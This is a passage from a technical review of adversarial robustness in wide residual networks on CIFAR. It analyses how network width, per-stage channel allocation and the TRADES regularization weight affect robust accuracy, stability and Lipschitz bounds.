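| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 24.28 | 20.24 | 19.97 | 22.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 30.73 | 27.25 | 26.01 | 30.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 30.48 | 27.98 | 27.00 | 30.45 |

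Factor 5 leads only under PGD. Factor 10 leads under the other three attacks on both datasets, by 0.34 to 0.99 points. FAB deserves the most weight because it gives the lowest robust accuracy in every row, and so the tightest upper bound on true robust accuracy. Under FAB, factor 10 leads by 0.55 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100.

Even under PGD, the ranking changes with the attack's step size, so it is weak evidence about the networks. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues also ran 20 steps with the smaller step size of 0.003, and factor 10 led factor 5 by 55.98% to 55.71%. With 100 steps of 0.007, factor 5 led again, by 54.20% to 53.77%.

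None of this proves that factor 10 is better. The published spreads for this table are at most 0.11 points at λ = 6, but they come from restarting the attack three times, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the network were retrained. The three attacks that favour factor 10 may also all have been run against the same trained network, in which case a lucky training run would help it under all three. The figures do rule out a clear loss of robustness at factor 10 under TRADES, and they fit a small gain at least as well.

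The strongest evidence for the claim comes from plain adversarial training, where a width factor of 5 leads by 0.75 points under PGD. That is more than the spread of either set of runs (0.42 and 0.13), though three runs is very few. In the preprint the lead is only 0.37 points, apparently from one run per network. Rice and colleagues also used plain adversarial training, but in their width sweep robust error kept falling up to a factor of 20. Their networks had 28 layers and a different training schedule, and it is unclear from these two papers whether either difference explains the disagreement.

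Wider networks are clearly more accurate under attack than much thinner ones. The network with width factor 1 is far less accurate than both wider networks under every attack. DenseNet also improves with width, which here means its growth rate (the number of channels each layer adds). Raising the growth rate from 12 to 64 at λ = 6 increased robust accuracy under FAB from 40.07% to 51.74%.

### Accuracy against stability

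Wu and colleagues think the real trade-off is between natural accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy results from it. Zhang and colleagues had described the trade-off as one between natural and robust accuracy. But robust accuracy can't simply be the opposite of natural accuracy, because an image has to be correctly classified before it can be robust. If natural accuracy went to zero, robust accuracy would too.

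A constant classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is perfectly stable, but its natural and robust accuracy are both only 10%. A network has to lose some of that stability to learn anything, and for a while during training, natural and robust accuracy both rise as stability falls. Zhang and colleagues' toy example, with labels that alternate in narrow strips, isolates the same trade-off.

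The four groups of images support the idea that robust accuracy results from natural accuracy and stability. The "wrong and unstable" group stays close to 2% at all three widths, so by the counting formula, the change in robust accuracy is roughly the change in natural accuracy plus the change in stability. From width factor 1 to 5, that sum is 8.18 − 1.06 = 7.12 points, and robust accuracy rose by 6.64. From 5 to 10, the sum is 0.46 − 1.02 = −0.56 points, and robust accuracy fell by 0.27. The approximation works well partly because PGD rarely changes a wrong answer, and it would be less accurate under an attack that did so more often.

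One could reasonably prefer Zhang and colleagues' boundary error because it leaves out stable wrong answers, which are useless in a robust classifier. Under Wu and colleagues' measure, a network can raise its stability just by being wrong more consistently. Their measure does have the advantage of matching the TRADES penalty, which also covers the images the network gets wrong.

The trade-off did not always hold when Wu and colleagues measured nine published robust models. Pretraining on other data mainly raised natural accuracy and slightly lowered stability, while a method that constrains the network's features to a sphere mainly raised stability. Carmon and colleagues' training with extra unlabelled images raised both.

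Adversarial weight perturbation trains a network to withstand small worst-case changes to its weights as well as to the image. A WRN-34-10 trained this way with λ = 6 had a natural accuracy of 84.82% and a stability of 73.95%, apparently under the same PGD attack. The ordinary TRADES network with the same width and λ had 84.90% and 67.25%. Changing the training method thus raised stability by 6.7 points and lowered natural accuracy by only 0.08 points. The gain in stability was about three times what the TRADES networks lost when Wu and colleagues widened them from factor 1 to factor 10.

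### Robust overfitting as a loss of stability

Wu and colleagues used the same measure to reinterpret robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues described earlier. They trained with the original TRADES schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold after 75 epochs and again after 90. Towards the end of training, robust accuracy declined but natural accuracy did not, and stability kept falling. They concluded that robust overfitting is mainly a loss of stability.

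The conclusion follows almost directly from those curves, because robust accuracy is natural accuracy minus the share of images that are classified correctly but unstable. If natural accuracy holds up while robust accuracy falls, more of the correctly classified images must have become unstable. This correctly identifies which images account for the drop, but it doesn't explain why longer training makes them unstable. Stability also falls early in training, while robust accuracy is still improving, so falling stability isn't by itself a warning sign.

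For their main experiments, they switched to a schedule that halves the learning rate after every pass through the training data from the 75th onwards. This shortens the time spent at very low learning rates, when most of the overfitting happens, so it works much like early stopping. The fall in stability with width doesn't depend on this schedule. Under the original one, they compared networks with widening factors of 1, 3, 5 and 10, each at its highest robust accuracy, and stability fell with each increase in width.

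## The view that where the width goes matters more than how much

Wu and colleagues set one widening factor for the whole network, so every part of it grew together. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, changed the width of each of the three groups of blocks separately and concluded that adding width everywhere is the mistake. They found that width in the first two groups, or stages, makes an adversarially trained network more robust, while too much width in the last stage makes it less robust. (Quanquan Gu is an author of both papers.)

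### Varying one stage at a time

They started from a WRN-34-10, which has five residual blocks in each stage, and described its width as 10-10-10, one widening factor per stage. They kept two stages at 10 and reduced the other to 8, 6, 4 or 2. They trained every network with plain adversarial training using 10-step PGD and tested it with 20-step PGD.

Narrowing either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy until the factor reached 4, and going from 4 to 2 made little further difference. Narrowing the last stage had the opposite effect:

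| Widths | Parameters (millions) | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 | 46.16 | 87.13 | 52.04 |
| 10-10-8 | 33.80 | 87.17 | 52.62 |
| 10-10-6 | 24.10 | 86.80 | 53.57 |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05 | 87.03 | 54.28 |
| 10-10-2 | 12.66 | 86.79 | 53.95 |

The 10-10-4 network has 63% fewer weights than the standard WRN-34-10 and is 2.24 points more robust. Narrowing the last stage removes so many weights because that stage has the most channels and contains about three-quarters of the standard network's weights.

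Natural accuracy hardly changes, so the gain can't come from fewer ordinary mistakes. Of the images each network classified correctly, 59.7% withstood the attack at 10-10-10 and 62.4% at 10-10-4. Huang and colleagues also measured perturbation stability directly. It rose as they narrowed the last stage but fell, along with natural accuracy, when they narrowed the first or second. If width as such made networks unstable, narrowing any stage should have made them more stable.

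The last stage can also be too small. Removing the entire stage left the network about 2 points less robust than the standard one. Removing blocks rather than channels from the last stage also helped, but none of the 25 combinations of the best depth and width patterns beat 10-10-4.

They offer two conjectures about why the last stage differs. The early layers may need capacity to learn the attacked images, and the last stage is so close to the output that any instability there may affect the prediction more directly. They also derive an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but it rises with the width of every layer, so it doesn't explain why narrowing helps only at the end.

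They report no repeat runs for these networks, but two of the configurations appear twice in their results, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The standard network scores 52.04% in one place and 51.43% in another, and the 10-10-4 network scores 54.28% and 54.99%. A gap of 0.6 or 0.7 points could therefore be noise, and the data don't show whether 10-10-4 or 10-10-2 is better. The 2.24-point gain is probably real, because it is more than three times as large and robust accuracy rose at every step from 10 down to 4.

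A much larger experiment by another group supports this view. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022; a different Huang) gave each of the three stages one of eight widening factors between 4 and 20 and trained all 512 combinations, using TRADES with λ = 6. In the most robust networks, the average widening factors were in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1, close to the 2.5 : 2.5 : 1 of the 10-10-4 pattern. The least robust networks had wide last stages. Total width was not substantially correlated with robustness.

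### Widening the 10-10-4 pattern

If the standard network's only fault was its shape, a better-shaped network might keep improving as it grew. Huang and colleagues tested this by multiplying all three factors of the 10-10-4 pattern by the same number.

| Scale | Widths | Parameters (millions) | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07 | 80.61 | 50.90 |
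| 0.5 | 5-5-2 | 4.27 | 84.31 | 54.07 |
| 1 | 10-10-4 | 17.05 | 87.00 | 54.99 |
| 1.5 | 15-15-6 | 38.33 | 87.68 | 55.33 |
| 2 | 20-20-8 | 68.12 | 88.12 | 55.35 |

The first doubling of width adds 3.17 points of robust accuracy, the second 0.92 and the third only 0.36. The last gain is smaller than the difference between the two figures reported for the same 10-10-4 network, so it could easily be noise. Widening never clearly hurts here, but going beyond 10-10-4 quadruples the number of weights and adds almost no robust accuracy.

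Natural accuracy keeps rising after robust accuracy has levelled off. Roughly 63% or 64% of correctly classified images withstand the attack at every scale, so a wider network of this shape classifies more images correctly, but its correct answers are no more likely to survive the attack. Stability over all images was higher in the smallest network than in the wider ones, as Wu and colleagues would expect. Some of that difference probably comes from the small network's wrong answers, which PGD rarely changes. A better distribution of width therefore improves robustness but doesn't remove the diminishing returns.

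The 5-5-2 network, perhaps the most striking entry, has less than a tenth of the standard WRN-34-10's weights and is about 2 points more robust. But its results don't include a uniform 5-5-5 network for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from its shape. In Wu and colleagues' runs with plain adversarial training, a uniform width factor of 5 also did slightly better than 10.

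### WRN-34-12 against WRN-34-R

Huang and colleagues named the 20-20-8 network WRN-34-R and compared it with a uniform WRN-34-12, which has nearly the same number of weights (66.5 million against 68.1 million). They used plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART (a variant that treats misclassified images differently) and Carmon and colleagues' method with 500,000 extra images. These are the results at each network's best checkpoint:

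| Training | Natural, WRN-34-12 (%) | Natural, WRN-34-R (%) | AutoAttack, WRN-34-12 (%) | AutoAttack, WRN-34-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.20 | 87.85 | 49.18 | 50.03 |
| TRADES | 84.59 | 86.02 | 51.83 | 53.46 |
| MART | 82.62 | 83.69 | 51.21 | 52.48 |
| 500,000 extra images | 90.36 | 90.56 | 60.96 | 61.56 |

WRN-34-R leads in every row on both measures, by 0.60 to 1.63 points under AutoAttack. With TRADES, about half of that lead comes from classifying more images correctly before any attack. The shape also matters less than when training stops. A WRN-34-R trained to the end with TRADES scored 50.90%, below the uniform network at its best checkpoint.

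With plain adversarial training, WRN-34-R leads by 2.26 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.85 under AutoAttack. The experiments on separate stages used plain adversarial training and PGD, so the 2.24-point gain from narrowing the last stage might also shrink under a stronger attack.

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained both networks again, using TRADES with λ = 6 and three runs each. WRN-34-12 reached 51.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and WRN-34-R reached 53.23%, with spreads below 0.1 points across runs. WRN-34-R's advantage of about 1.3 points is therefore reproducible.

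However, WRN-34-R needs about twice as much computation as WRN-34-12, although the two networks have the same number of weights. In a standard wide ResNet, all three stages take about the same amount of computation, because the later ones have more channels but smaller grids. WRN-34-R's first two stages are 20/12 as wide as WRN-34-12's, so they need about 2.8 times as much computation, while its last stage needs 0.44 times as much. The average over the three stages is about twice as much, which matches the counts by Huang, Lu and colleagues of 19.1 billion operations per image for WRN-34-R and 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12.

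A uniform WRN-46-14, which needs 18.6 billion operations, reached 52.63%. WRN-34-R's lead therefore falls to 0.6 points when computation is about equal, although the WRN-46-14 has nearly twice as many weights. On CIFAR-100 the lead is only 0.03 points, with 26.31% for WRN-34-R and 26.28% for the WRN-46-14. Whether two networks are equal in size depends on what one counts, so *GRAPE* (2026) treats parameter count, computation and the allocation of channels across stages as separate aspects of capacity.

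The original narrowing experiment doesn't have this problem. The 10-10-4 network has fewer weights and uses about 28% less computation than the 10-10-10 network, yet it is more robust under PGD. The experiment is better evidence that shape matters than WRN-34-R is, except that it lacks an AutoAttack test.

### Other networks and ImageNet

Huang and colleagues narrowed the last stage of three other designs without widening the rest. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.81 points for VGG-11 (an older network without residual connections), 0.20 for DenseNet-121 and 0.56 for a network designed by automated search. The last two gains are doubtful because the narrowed versions of those two networks have the same AutoAttack figures as each other at both the best and the final checkpoint, which suggests a copying error.

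In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) kept an ImageNet ResNet-50 at about 26 million parameters but made each stage 1.5 times as wide as the one before, instead of twice as wide. This widened the early stages and narrowed the last, and accuracy under ten-step PGD with a limit of 4/255 rose from 30.43% to 32.04%. Tripling the width at each stage instead lowered accuracy to 29.36%. When they later widened an improved network from 46 to 104 million parameters, it gained another 1.75 points, so extra width still helped on this larger dataset.

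### Changing the architecture or the loss

Huang and colleagues regard their findings as consistent with those of Wu and colleagues, and both groups hold that wider networks tend to be less stable under attack. Wu and colleagues respond by raising λ in the loss while keeping the network's width uniform, whereas Huang and colleagues narrow the last stage and don't change the loss.

Wu and colleagues disagree with Huang and colleagues about why a wider network may do no better than a narrower one. If a WRN-34-10 did no better than a WRN-34-5, Wu and colleagues might say its λ was too low. Huang and colleagues might say the added width helped in the first two stages and hurt in the last, and that the effects roughly cancelled.

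To separate these explanations, we would need to know how each shape performs at its own best λ, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. They kept the settings from the original paper for each training method, so λ was the same for WRN-34-12 and WRN-34-R. In plain adversarial training, λ is 1 by definition. Huang, Lu and colleagues also used a single value, λ = 6, for both networks and for all 512 of their width combinations.

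The comparisons are still useful to anyone who plans to train with the default settings, since WRN-34-R is more robust than WRN-34-12 under those settings. But they can't show that reshaping works better than raising λ. If wide networks do need a larger λ, the uniform WRN-34-12 was trained with too small a value, and better tuning would remove some of its deficit. WRN-34-R might also gain from tuning, because its first two stages are wider than WRN-34-12's. We can't tell from the two papers which network would gain more.

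The natural accuracies suggest that reshaping a network is not equivalent to raising λ. Raising λ usually lowers natural accuracy, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments. Narrowing the last stage from 10 to 4 lowered it by only 0.1 points, and WRN-34-R has higher natural and robust accuracy than WRN-34-12 under all four training methods. With a larger λ, the uniform network might match the reshaped one in robust accuracy, but it would probably fall further behind in natural accuracy.

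Huang and colleagues compare reshaping the network with raising λ, using AutoAttack leaderboard scores for models trained with the 500,000 extra images. Their reshaped WRN-34-R scores 61.56%, and Wu and colleagues' WRN-34-15, trained with a larger λ, scores 60.65%. The 0.91-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the training recipes differed too. In Huang and colleagues' own runs, the uniform WRN-34-12 scored 60.96%, which also beats the WRN-34-15. Both the WRN-34-12 and the WRN-34-R used the original λ, which leaves a difference of 0.60 points for the change of shape.

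The two remedies can be used together. The missing experiment is to train WRN-34-12 and WRN-34-R at several values of λ each and compare their best results under AutoAttack. If WRN-34-R's lead vanished, reshaping would mainly be a way to avoid the heavy computation of tuning λ on a large network. If the lead survived, widening the network uniformly would be a poor way to add width even with a well-chosen λ.

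## Whether wider networks are really less stable, and why

The evidence that wider networks are less stable is weak under TRADES with λ = 6. Stability fell between widening factors 1 and 10 only because the network gave fewer wrong answers that were stable. Whether the wider network is really less stable therefore depends on how the attack treats images that are already misclassified.

### How PGD treats a wrong answer

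Standard PGD pushes a misclassified image away from its correct class, not from the class the network predicted. Huang and colleagues define their attack this way, with the true label in the loss. Wu and colleagues also use the standard attack and describe no special treatment for misclassified images.

This is a serious problem because, with cross-entropy, raising the score of a wrong class increases the loss at a rate equal to that class's current probability. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for "frog". Raising the score for "dog" increases the loss two and a half times as fast as raising the score for "frog". PGD will therefore tend to strengthen "dog", even though the image counts as unstable only if the network's answer changes from "dog" to something else.

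At λ = 6, about 91% of the thin network's wrong answers survived PGD, compared with about 87% for the network with width factor 10. Suppose an attack aimed at each network's own prediction left the same share of wrong answers unchanged in both. The wider network would then be more stable if that share was below 74%, based on Wu and colleagues' figures. A share that low seems quite likely, since only 63% or 64% of correct answers survive PGD and wrong answers tend to be less confident. Running this attack would settle the matter and requires no retraining.

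### Stability among correct answers

Another way round the problem is to leave out the wrong answers. Dividing robust accuracy by natural accuracy gives the share of correct answers that survive the attack. These shares are computed from Wu and colleagues' averages over three runs:

| Training | λ | Factor 1 (%) | Factor 5 (%) | Factor 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
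| TRADES | 12 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| TRADES | 18 | 67.0 | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| Plain | 1 | 62.1 | 59.3 | 58.5 |
| Plain | 1.25 | 66.5 | 62.7 | 60.3 |
| Plain | 1.5 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 62.3 |
| Plain | 1.75 | 68.4 | 64.8 | 62.7 |
| Plain | 2 | 68.1 | 64.8 | 65.3 |

At all six weights tested with TRADES, including the three left out of the table, width factor 1 has the lowest share, factor 5 has the highest, and factor 10 is in between. Widening from 1 to 10 raised the share by 0.6 to 1.6 points, and widening from 5 to 10 lowered it by 0.7 to 1.2 points. So the claim that stability falls steadily with width doesn't hold for correct answers under TRADES.

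It looks much better under plain adversarial training, where the share falls by 3 to 6 points between factors 1 and 10. But this comparison is unfair to the wider network, because the extra images it classifies correctly are probably harder. Suppose a thin network classifies 70 images correctly, and 45 of them stay correct under attack. A wider network behaves identically on those 70 but classifies 10 more correctly, of which only 2 stay correct under attack. Its share is 59% instead of 64%, although no image has become less stable.

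Comparing factors 5 and 10 mostly avoids this problem, since their natural accuracies differ by less than 2 points. For λ from 1 to 1.75, the wider network has a lower share of surviving answers and a robust accuracy 0.7 to 1.1 points lower. Some of these gaps are within the spread across runs, but the wider network is lower in all four.

The exception is λ = 2, where factor 10 moves ahead, but one of the figures there may be a mistake. Between λ = 1.75 and λ = 2, robust accuracy at factor 10 jumps 2.1 points, while natural accuracy and stability each change by about 0.1 or less. For all three figures to be right, the share of images that are both misclassified and unstable would have to rise from 2.5% to 4.7%.

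The best evidence that extra width can reduce stability therefore comes from this comparison and from Huang and colleagues' experiment, in which narrowing the last stage made correct answers more stable and left natural accuracy almost unchanged. Both used plain adversarial training on networks that were already wide.

### From stability to the slope of the loss

Wu and colleagues' explanation for the lower stability begins with the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply the loss can rise near an image. For an ℓ∞ attack it is

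$$K = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y)\|_1$$

The gradient has one slope for each colour value in the image, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of those slopes. An attacker who moves every colour value by ε can raise the loss by at most ε times this sum, which gives

$$\max_{\hat{x}}\big(L(\theta,\hat{x},y) - L(\theta,x,y)\big) \le \epsilon K$$

The left side is the robustness penalty in Wu and colleagues' general loss. For example, if the slopes never add up to more than 20 anywhere within the limit, no attack can raise the loss by more than 20 × 8/255, or about 0.63.

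The inequality guarantees a small penalty when K is small, but the penalty can also be small when K is large, because the loss might be steep only in a tiny region, or rise and then fall again. K also doesn't directly measure stability. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes them change ten times as fast, but the highest score stays the highest, so every prediction is as stable as before.

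### The bound that grows with width

The next step connects K to width. Wu and colleagues consider a fully connected network with H layers of m units each, in which every unit applies a ReLU (it passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero). Their Lemma 4.2 states that, with high probability over the random starting weights,

$$\|\nabla_x L(f(x'), y)\|_2 = O(\sqrt{mH})$$

for every x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε of the image. In words, the gradient's length is at most some constant times √(mH). They take this as the theoretical reason why wider networks are more vulnerable.

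The lemma assumes that the first and last layers stay fixed and that the weights in between stay very close to their starting values. More precisely, each layer's weights may move a total distance of at most R/√m, and R/√m + ε must be at most c/(H⁶(log m)³) for some small constant c. The width must also be at least the number of inputs, d, and the loss must not change too fast as the network's output changes.

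Most of the proof comes from Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, who showed that adversarial training of a wide enough network gets close to the lowest robust training loss available near its starting weights. It goes roughly as follows:

1. For any one input, each ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it, so a layer of them acts like a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. The gradient of the network's output is then a product of matrices, $a^\top D^{(H)}W^{(H)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}$, where a holds the output weights.
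2. At the starting weights, this product has length at most O(√(mH)). The √m comes from a, which has m random entries with a variance of 1 and so has a length of about √m. The layers in between contribute at most a factor of order √H.
3. Training and the attack change the product by at most O((R/√m + ε)^{1/3} H²√(m log m)). The condition on R/√m + ε keeps this below the size of the first term.
4. Adding the two terms gives O(√(mH)) for the network's output, and the assumption about the loss carries the bound over to the loss.

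### Whether the gradient itself grows

An upper bound that grows with width doesn't show that the gradient grows. A direct check using the proof's starting weights suggests that the gradient does not grow with width.

The bound that Wu and colleagues take from Gao and colleagues applies to the gradient at the first hidden layer, which has m entries. An attacker changes the input instead, so the gradient that matters is the one at the input. Each of its entries is a sum of m products, each multiplying an entry of the hidden-layer gradient by a first-layer weight. The hidden-layer gradient has a length of about √m, so its entries have a typical size of about 1. Gao and colleagues give the first-layer weights a variance of 2/m. Since the products have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the variance of their sum is about m × 2/m = 2. The input gradient has d entries, so its length is of order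 √d, however wide the network is.

This rough calculation ignores the dependence between layers, but Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) proved the result rigorously in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. They studied random networks with the same weight variances and, like Wu and colleagues' network, no bias terms. If the network is wide enough compared with its depth and number of inputs, its Lipschitz constant is of order √(d ln(eH)) for ℓ2 changes and d√(ln(eH)) for ℓ∞ changes. The upper and lower bounds match, so the order of the constant does not depend on width. With bias terms, their upper bound grows only logarithmically with width.

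For a single hidden layer, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) had already shown that the Lipschitz constant is of order √d at any width. He initialization, a common choice in practice, divides these bounds by √d, so they still don't depend on the width.

Lemma 4.2 is still correct but loose. Its √m bound would be tight only if the hidden-layer gradient aligned with the few directions that the first layer can pass back to the input, and in a random network it mostly doesn't. Training might align them. The lemma allows enough change during training for some growth with width, but the proof doesn't show that this growth happens.

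### Other limits of the lemma

The lemma also applies only to attacks far smaller than those in the experiments. For a network with 34 layers of 640 units, H⁶(log m)³ is about 400 billion, so ε can be at most c divided by that number. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length 1. On that scale, changing every colour value in an image of medium brightness by 8/255 is a change of about 0.06. Even for a two-layer network of the same width, the limit would be c/17,000. Making the network wider lowers the limit further.

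The mismatch between norms is a smaller problem. The lemma uses ℓ2, while the experiments use ℓ∞, for which the ℓ1 norm of the gradient matters. The ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ2 norm, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10 images, but √d is the same at every width.

A more basic gap is that λ doesn't appear in the lemma. The bound applies to any weights close enough to the starting point, however training reached them. We therefore can't use it to determine how a wide network differs from a thin one when both are trained with λ = 6, or how much a larger λ would help.

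### Huang and colleagues' bound

Huang and colleagues derive their bound more simply. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of how much each layer can stretch its input. For a layer whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, random matrix theory gives an upper limit on the expected stretch, so

$$K \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

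where K is now the constant for the network's output and hⱼ is the width of layer j. If every σ stays the same, doubling the width multiplies the factor for each hidden layer by √2, and these factors compound with depth.

But σ normally shrinks as width grows. At initialization, a hidden layer of width h usually has σ = √(2/h), which makes its factor 2√h × √(2/h), or about 2.8 at any width. Any growth with width must then come from the first or last layer. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) restates both groups' bounds for an initialization close to Gao and colleagues', and both bounds grow as √m. Dirksen and colleagues' result implies that both are loose for random networks of this kind.

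After training, the result depends on how σ changes with width. Huang and colleagues plot the weights from three layers of one trained WRN-34-10 to check that they look Gaussian, but plots from a single network can't show how the spread of the weights changes with width. Trained weights also aren't independent. The version for convolutional networks has a further problem, because the matrix that represents a convolution is mostly zeros and repeats the same few weights many times, so its entries are far from independent Gaussians.

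### Measured Lipschitz constants

Both groups also measured the constant in trained networks, which is better evidence than the bounds. Wu and colleagues trained wide ResNets with TRADES and recorded the largest ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient over the ten attack steps in each training iteration. Wider networks generally had larger values. Ten steps may miss the steepest place near an image, so these values are underestimates, but the comparison uses the relevant norm and a realistic ε.

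Huang and colleagues used a different measure on the CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they divided the change in the network's scores under 20-step PGD by the size of the change to the image, then averaged the ratios. When they narrowed the last stage, the average ratio fell and stability rose, as the theory predicts. The same happened when they shrank the whole 10-10-4 pattern to a quarter of its width, although natural accuracy also fell considerably.

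Their results for the first two stages fit the theory less well. Narrowing the first stage lowered the ratio for the blocks in that stage but not for the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered it for the whole network, but stability and natural accuracy both fell. A network can therefore have a lower Lipschitz constant and still be less stable, probably because it separates the classes less well, so a smaller change in its scores can change its answer.

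WRN-34-R fits their account of the last stage. Its ratio is higher than WRN-34-12's in the first two stages, where it is wider, but lower in the last stage and for the whole network.

Measured constants tend to rise with width, but the √m bounds don't explain why. A simpler explanation is that wide networks fit the clean images more closely. To confidently assign two similar images to different classes, a network needs scores that change steeply between them. If this is right, the steepness comes from what the network has learned, and a larger λ would work by penalizing it more heavily. The explanation fits the lower clean loss that Wu and colleagues saw in wide networks, but neither group tested it directly.

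### Theory in favour of larger networks

Other theoretical results suggest that size helps. According to Dirksen and colleagues' summary of Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues' "law of robustness", a network that fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has many more parameters than training points. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because a large network can still have a large constant. The law also covers only ℓ2 changes and exact fitting, while adversarial training often fits the data only approximately. Gao and colleagues, whose lemmas Wu and colleagues use, also proved that fitting training points robustly takes more capacity than fitting only the clean points, by a factor that grows with the number of inputs.

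Zhu and colleagues get a bound that rises with width, then falls and levels off. For the initialization they use to compare the three bounds, it is of order √(L³m/o)·e^(−m/L³) + 1, with L layers and o outputs. Their bound gets worse with depth under this initialization and under He's, but better under LeCun's, which starts with smaller weights. In their experiments on MNIST, sensitivity also rose and then fell with width. However, they used ordinary training and measured the average effect of *random* changes to the image, which are much weaker than an attack. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) used real attacks, including AutoAttack, in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* and found larger networks more robust, but they didn't use adversarial training either.

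## Whether the regularization weight must grow with width

Raising λ as networks get wider could be good advice even though the Lipschitz bounds don't explain why wide networks would need it. Experiments can test this directly by measuring whether the best λ increases with width and how much keeping λ fixed lowers robust accuracy.

### The best λ at each width

Wu and colleagues trained their 34-layer networks using TRADES with six values of λ, from 6 to 21, and repeated each run three times. These are the average robust accuracies under PGD-20:

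| λ | Factor 1 (%) | Factor 5 (%) | Factor 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 |
| 9 | **48.01** | 55.34 | 55.29 |
| 12 | 47.87 | **55.61** | 55.98 |
| 15 | 47.15 | 55.49 | 55.96 |
| 18 | 47.02 | 55.43 | **56.43** |
| 21 | 46.26 | 55.31 | 56.07 |

The best regularization weight λ is 9 at width factor 1, 12 at factor 5 and 18 at factor 10. With each network at its best λ, factor 10 leads factor 5 by 0.82 points, whereas at λ = 6 it was slightly behind. A poorly chosen λ could therefore explain why the factor-10 network had seemed no better than the factor-5 network, which has a quarter of its weights.

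The peaks are rather flat, though. Every λ from 9 to 21 comes within 0.3 points of the best at factor 5, as does every λ from 6 to 12 at factor 1. Many of these gaps are no larger than the spread across runs, so the data don't locate either peak precisely. The contrast between the thinnest and widest networks is clearer: when λ rises from 9 to 18, factor 1 loses a full point and factor 10 gains about 1.1.

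Using λ = 12 at every width would lose 0.14 points at factor 1, nothing at factor 5 and 0.45 at factor 10, compared with the best λ for each width. At factor 10, raising λ from 6 to 12 gains 1.80 points, while the best λ gains 2.25. Most of the improvement comes from moving away from λ = 6, and matching λ to the width adds only a little more.

### What a larger λ costs

The same experiments suggest why the best λ increases. These are the changes when λ goes from 6 to 21:

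| Widening factor | Natural accuracy (points) | Stability (points) | Robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.31 | +5.84 | −1.55 |
| 5 | −5.19 | +5.88 | +0.86 |
| 10 | −3.16 | +4.86 | +1.89 |

Raising λ increases stability by five or six points at every width, with a slightly smaller gain in the widest network. The effect on natural accuracy varies much more, and the widest network loses less than half as much as the thinnest. This smaller loss is the main reason a larger λ is worthwhile in a wide network.

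That fits Mądry and colleagues' capacity argument at least as well as it fits the Lipschitz explanation. A network with more capacity can keep its predictions steady around each image and still tell the classes apart, so it can be trained with a heavier penalty. Wu and colleagues say instead that wide networks need the heavier penalty to make up for their lower stability. Both explanations support increasing the regularization weight with width.

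Stability may also help guide the choice of λ. At the best λ for each width, stability is 71.92% at width factor 1, 72.00% at factor 5 and 72.04% at factor 10. These values are strikingly close, though this could be a coincidence. If the pattern holds generally, a researcher could tune λ on a thin network, measure its stability, and then raise λ on a wide network until its stability matched.

It isn't general. Wu and colleagues ran a second grid with plain adversarial training, using λ from 1 to 2 in their general loss. (Early in training the attack sometimes fails and finds an image with a *lower* loss than the original, which makes the penalty negative. They set the penalty to zero in those cases.) These are the results at the best λ for each width:

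| Widening factor | Best λ | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) | Natural accuracy (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 49.24 | 74.04 | 70.34 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 54.36 | 83.95 | 67.31 |
| 10 | 2 | 55.78 | 85.41 | 65.71 |

The best λ increases with width again, but stability at the best λ falls by almost five points. The best λ at width factor 10 is the largest value tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

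The 55.78% questioned in the previous section may be a misprint for 53.78%, which would fit the neighbouring results well. If so, factor 10 would still do best at λ = 2, but it would stay behind factor 5 even after tuning. The case for a larger λ in plain adversarial training on wide networks doesn't depend on this figure, because robust accuracy at factor 10 rises steadily from 50.12% at λ = 1 to 53.65% at λ = 1.75, while at factor 1 it has already passed its peak by λ = 1.75.

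Gowal and colleagues found another sign that plain adversarial training puts too little weight on robustness. They trained a WRN-28-10 against changes of up to 9.6/255 and tested it at the usual 8/255. Robust accuracy under their combined attacks rose from 50.80% to 51.81%, close to the 51.91% they got with TRADES. Larger training attacks did not improve TRADES in the same way.

### Other attacks, datasets and networks

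All of these comparisons between values of λ use PGD, except for the last. The gain from a larger λ is considerably smaller under some other attacks. Wu and colleagues tested networks with λ = 6, 12 and 18 under four attacks, and at factor 10 the results were:

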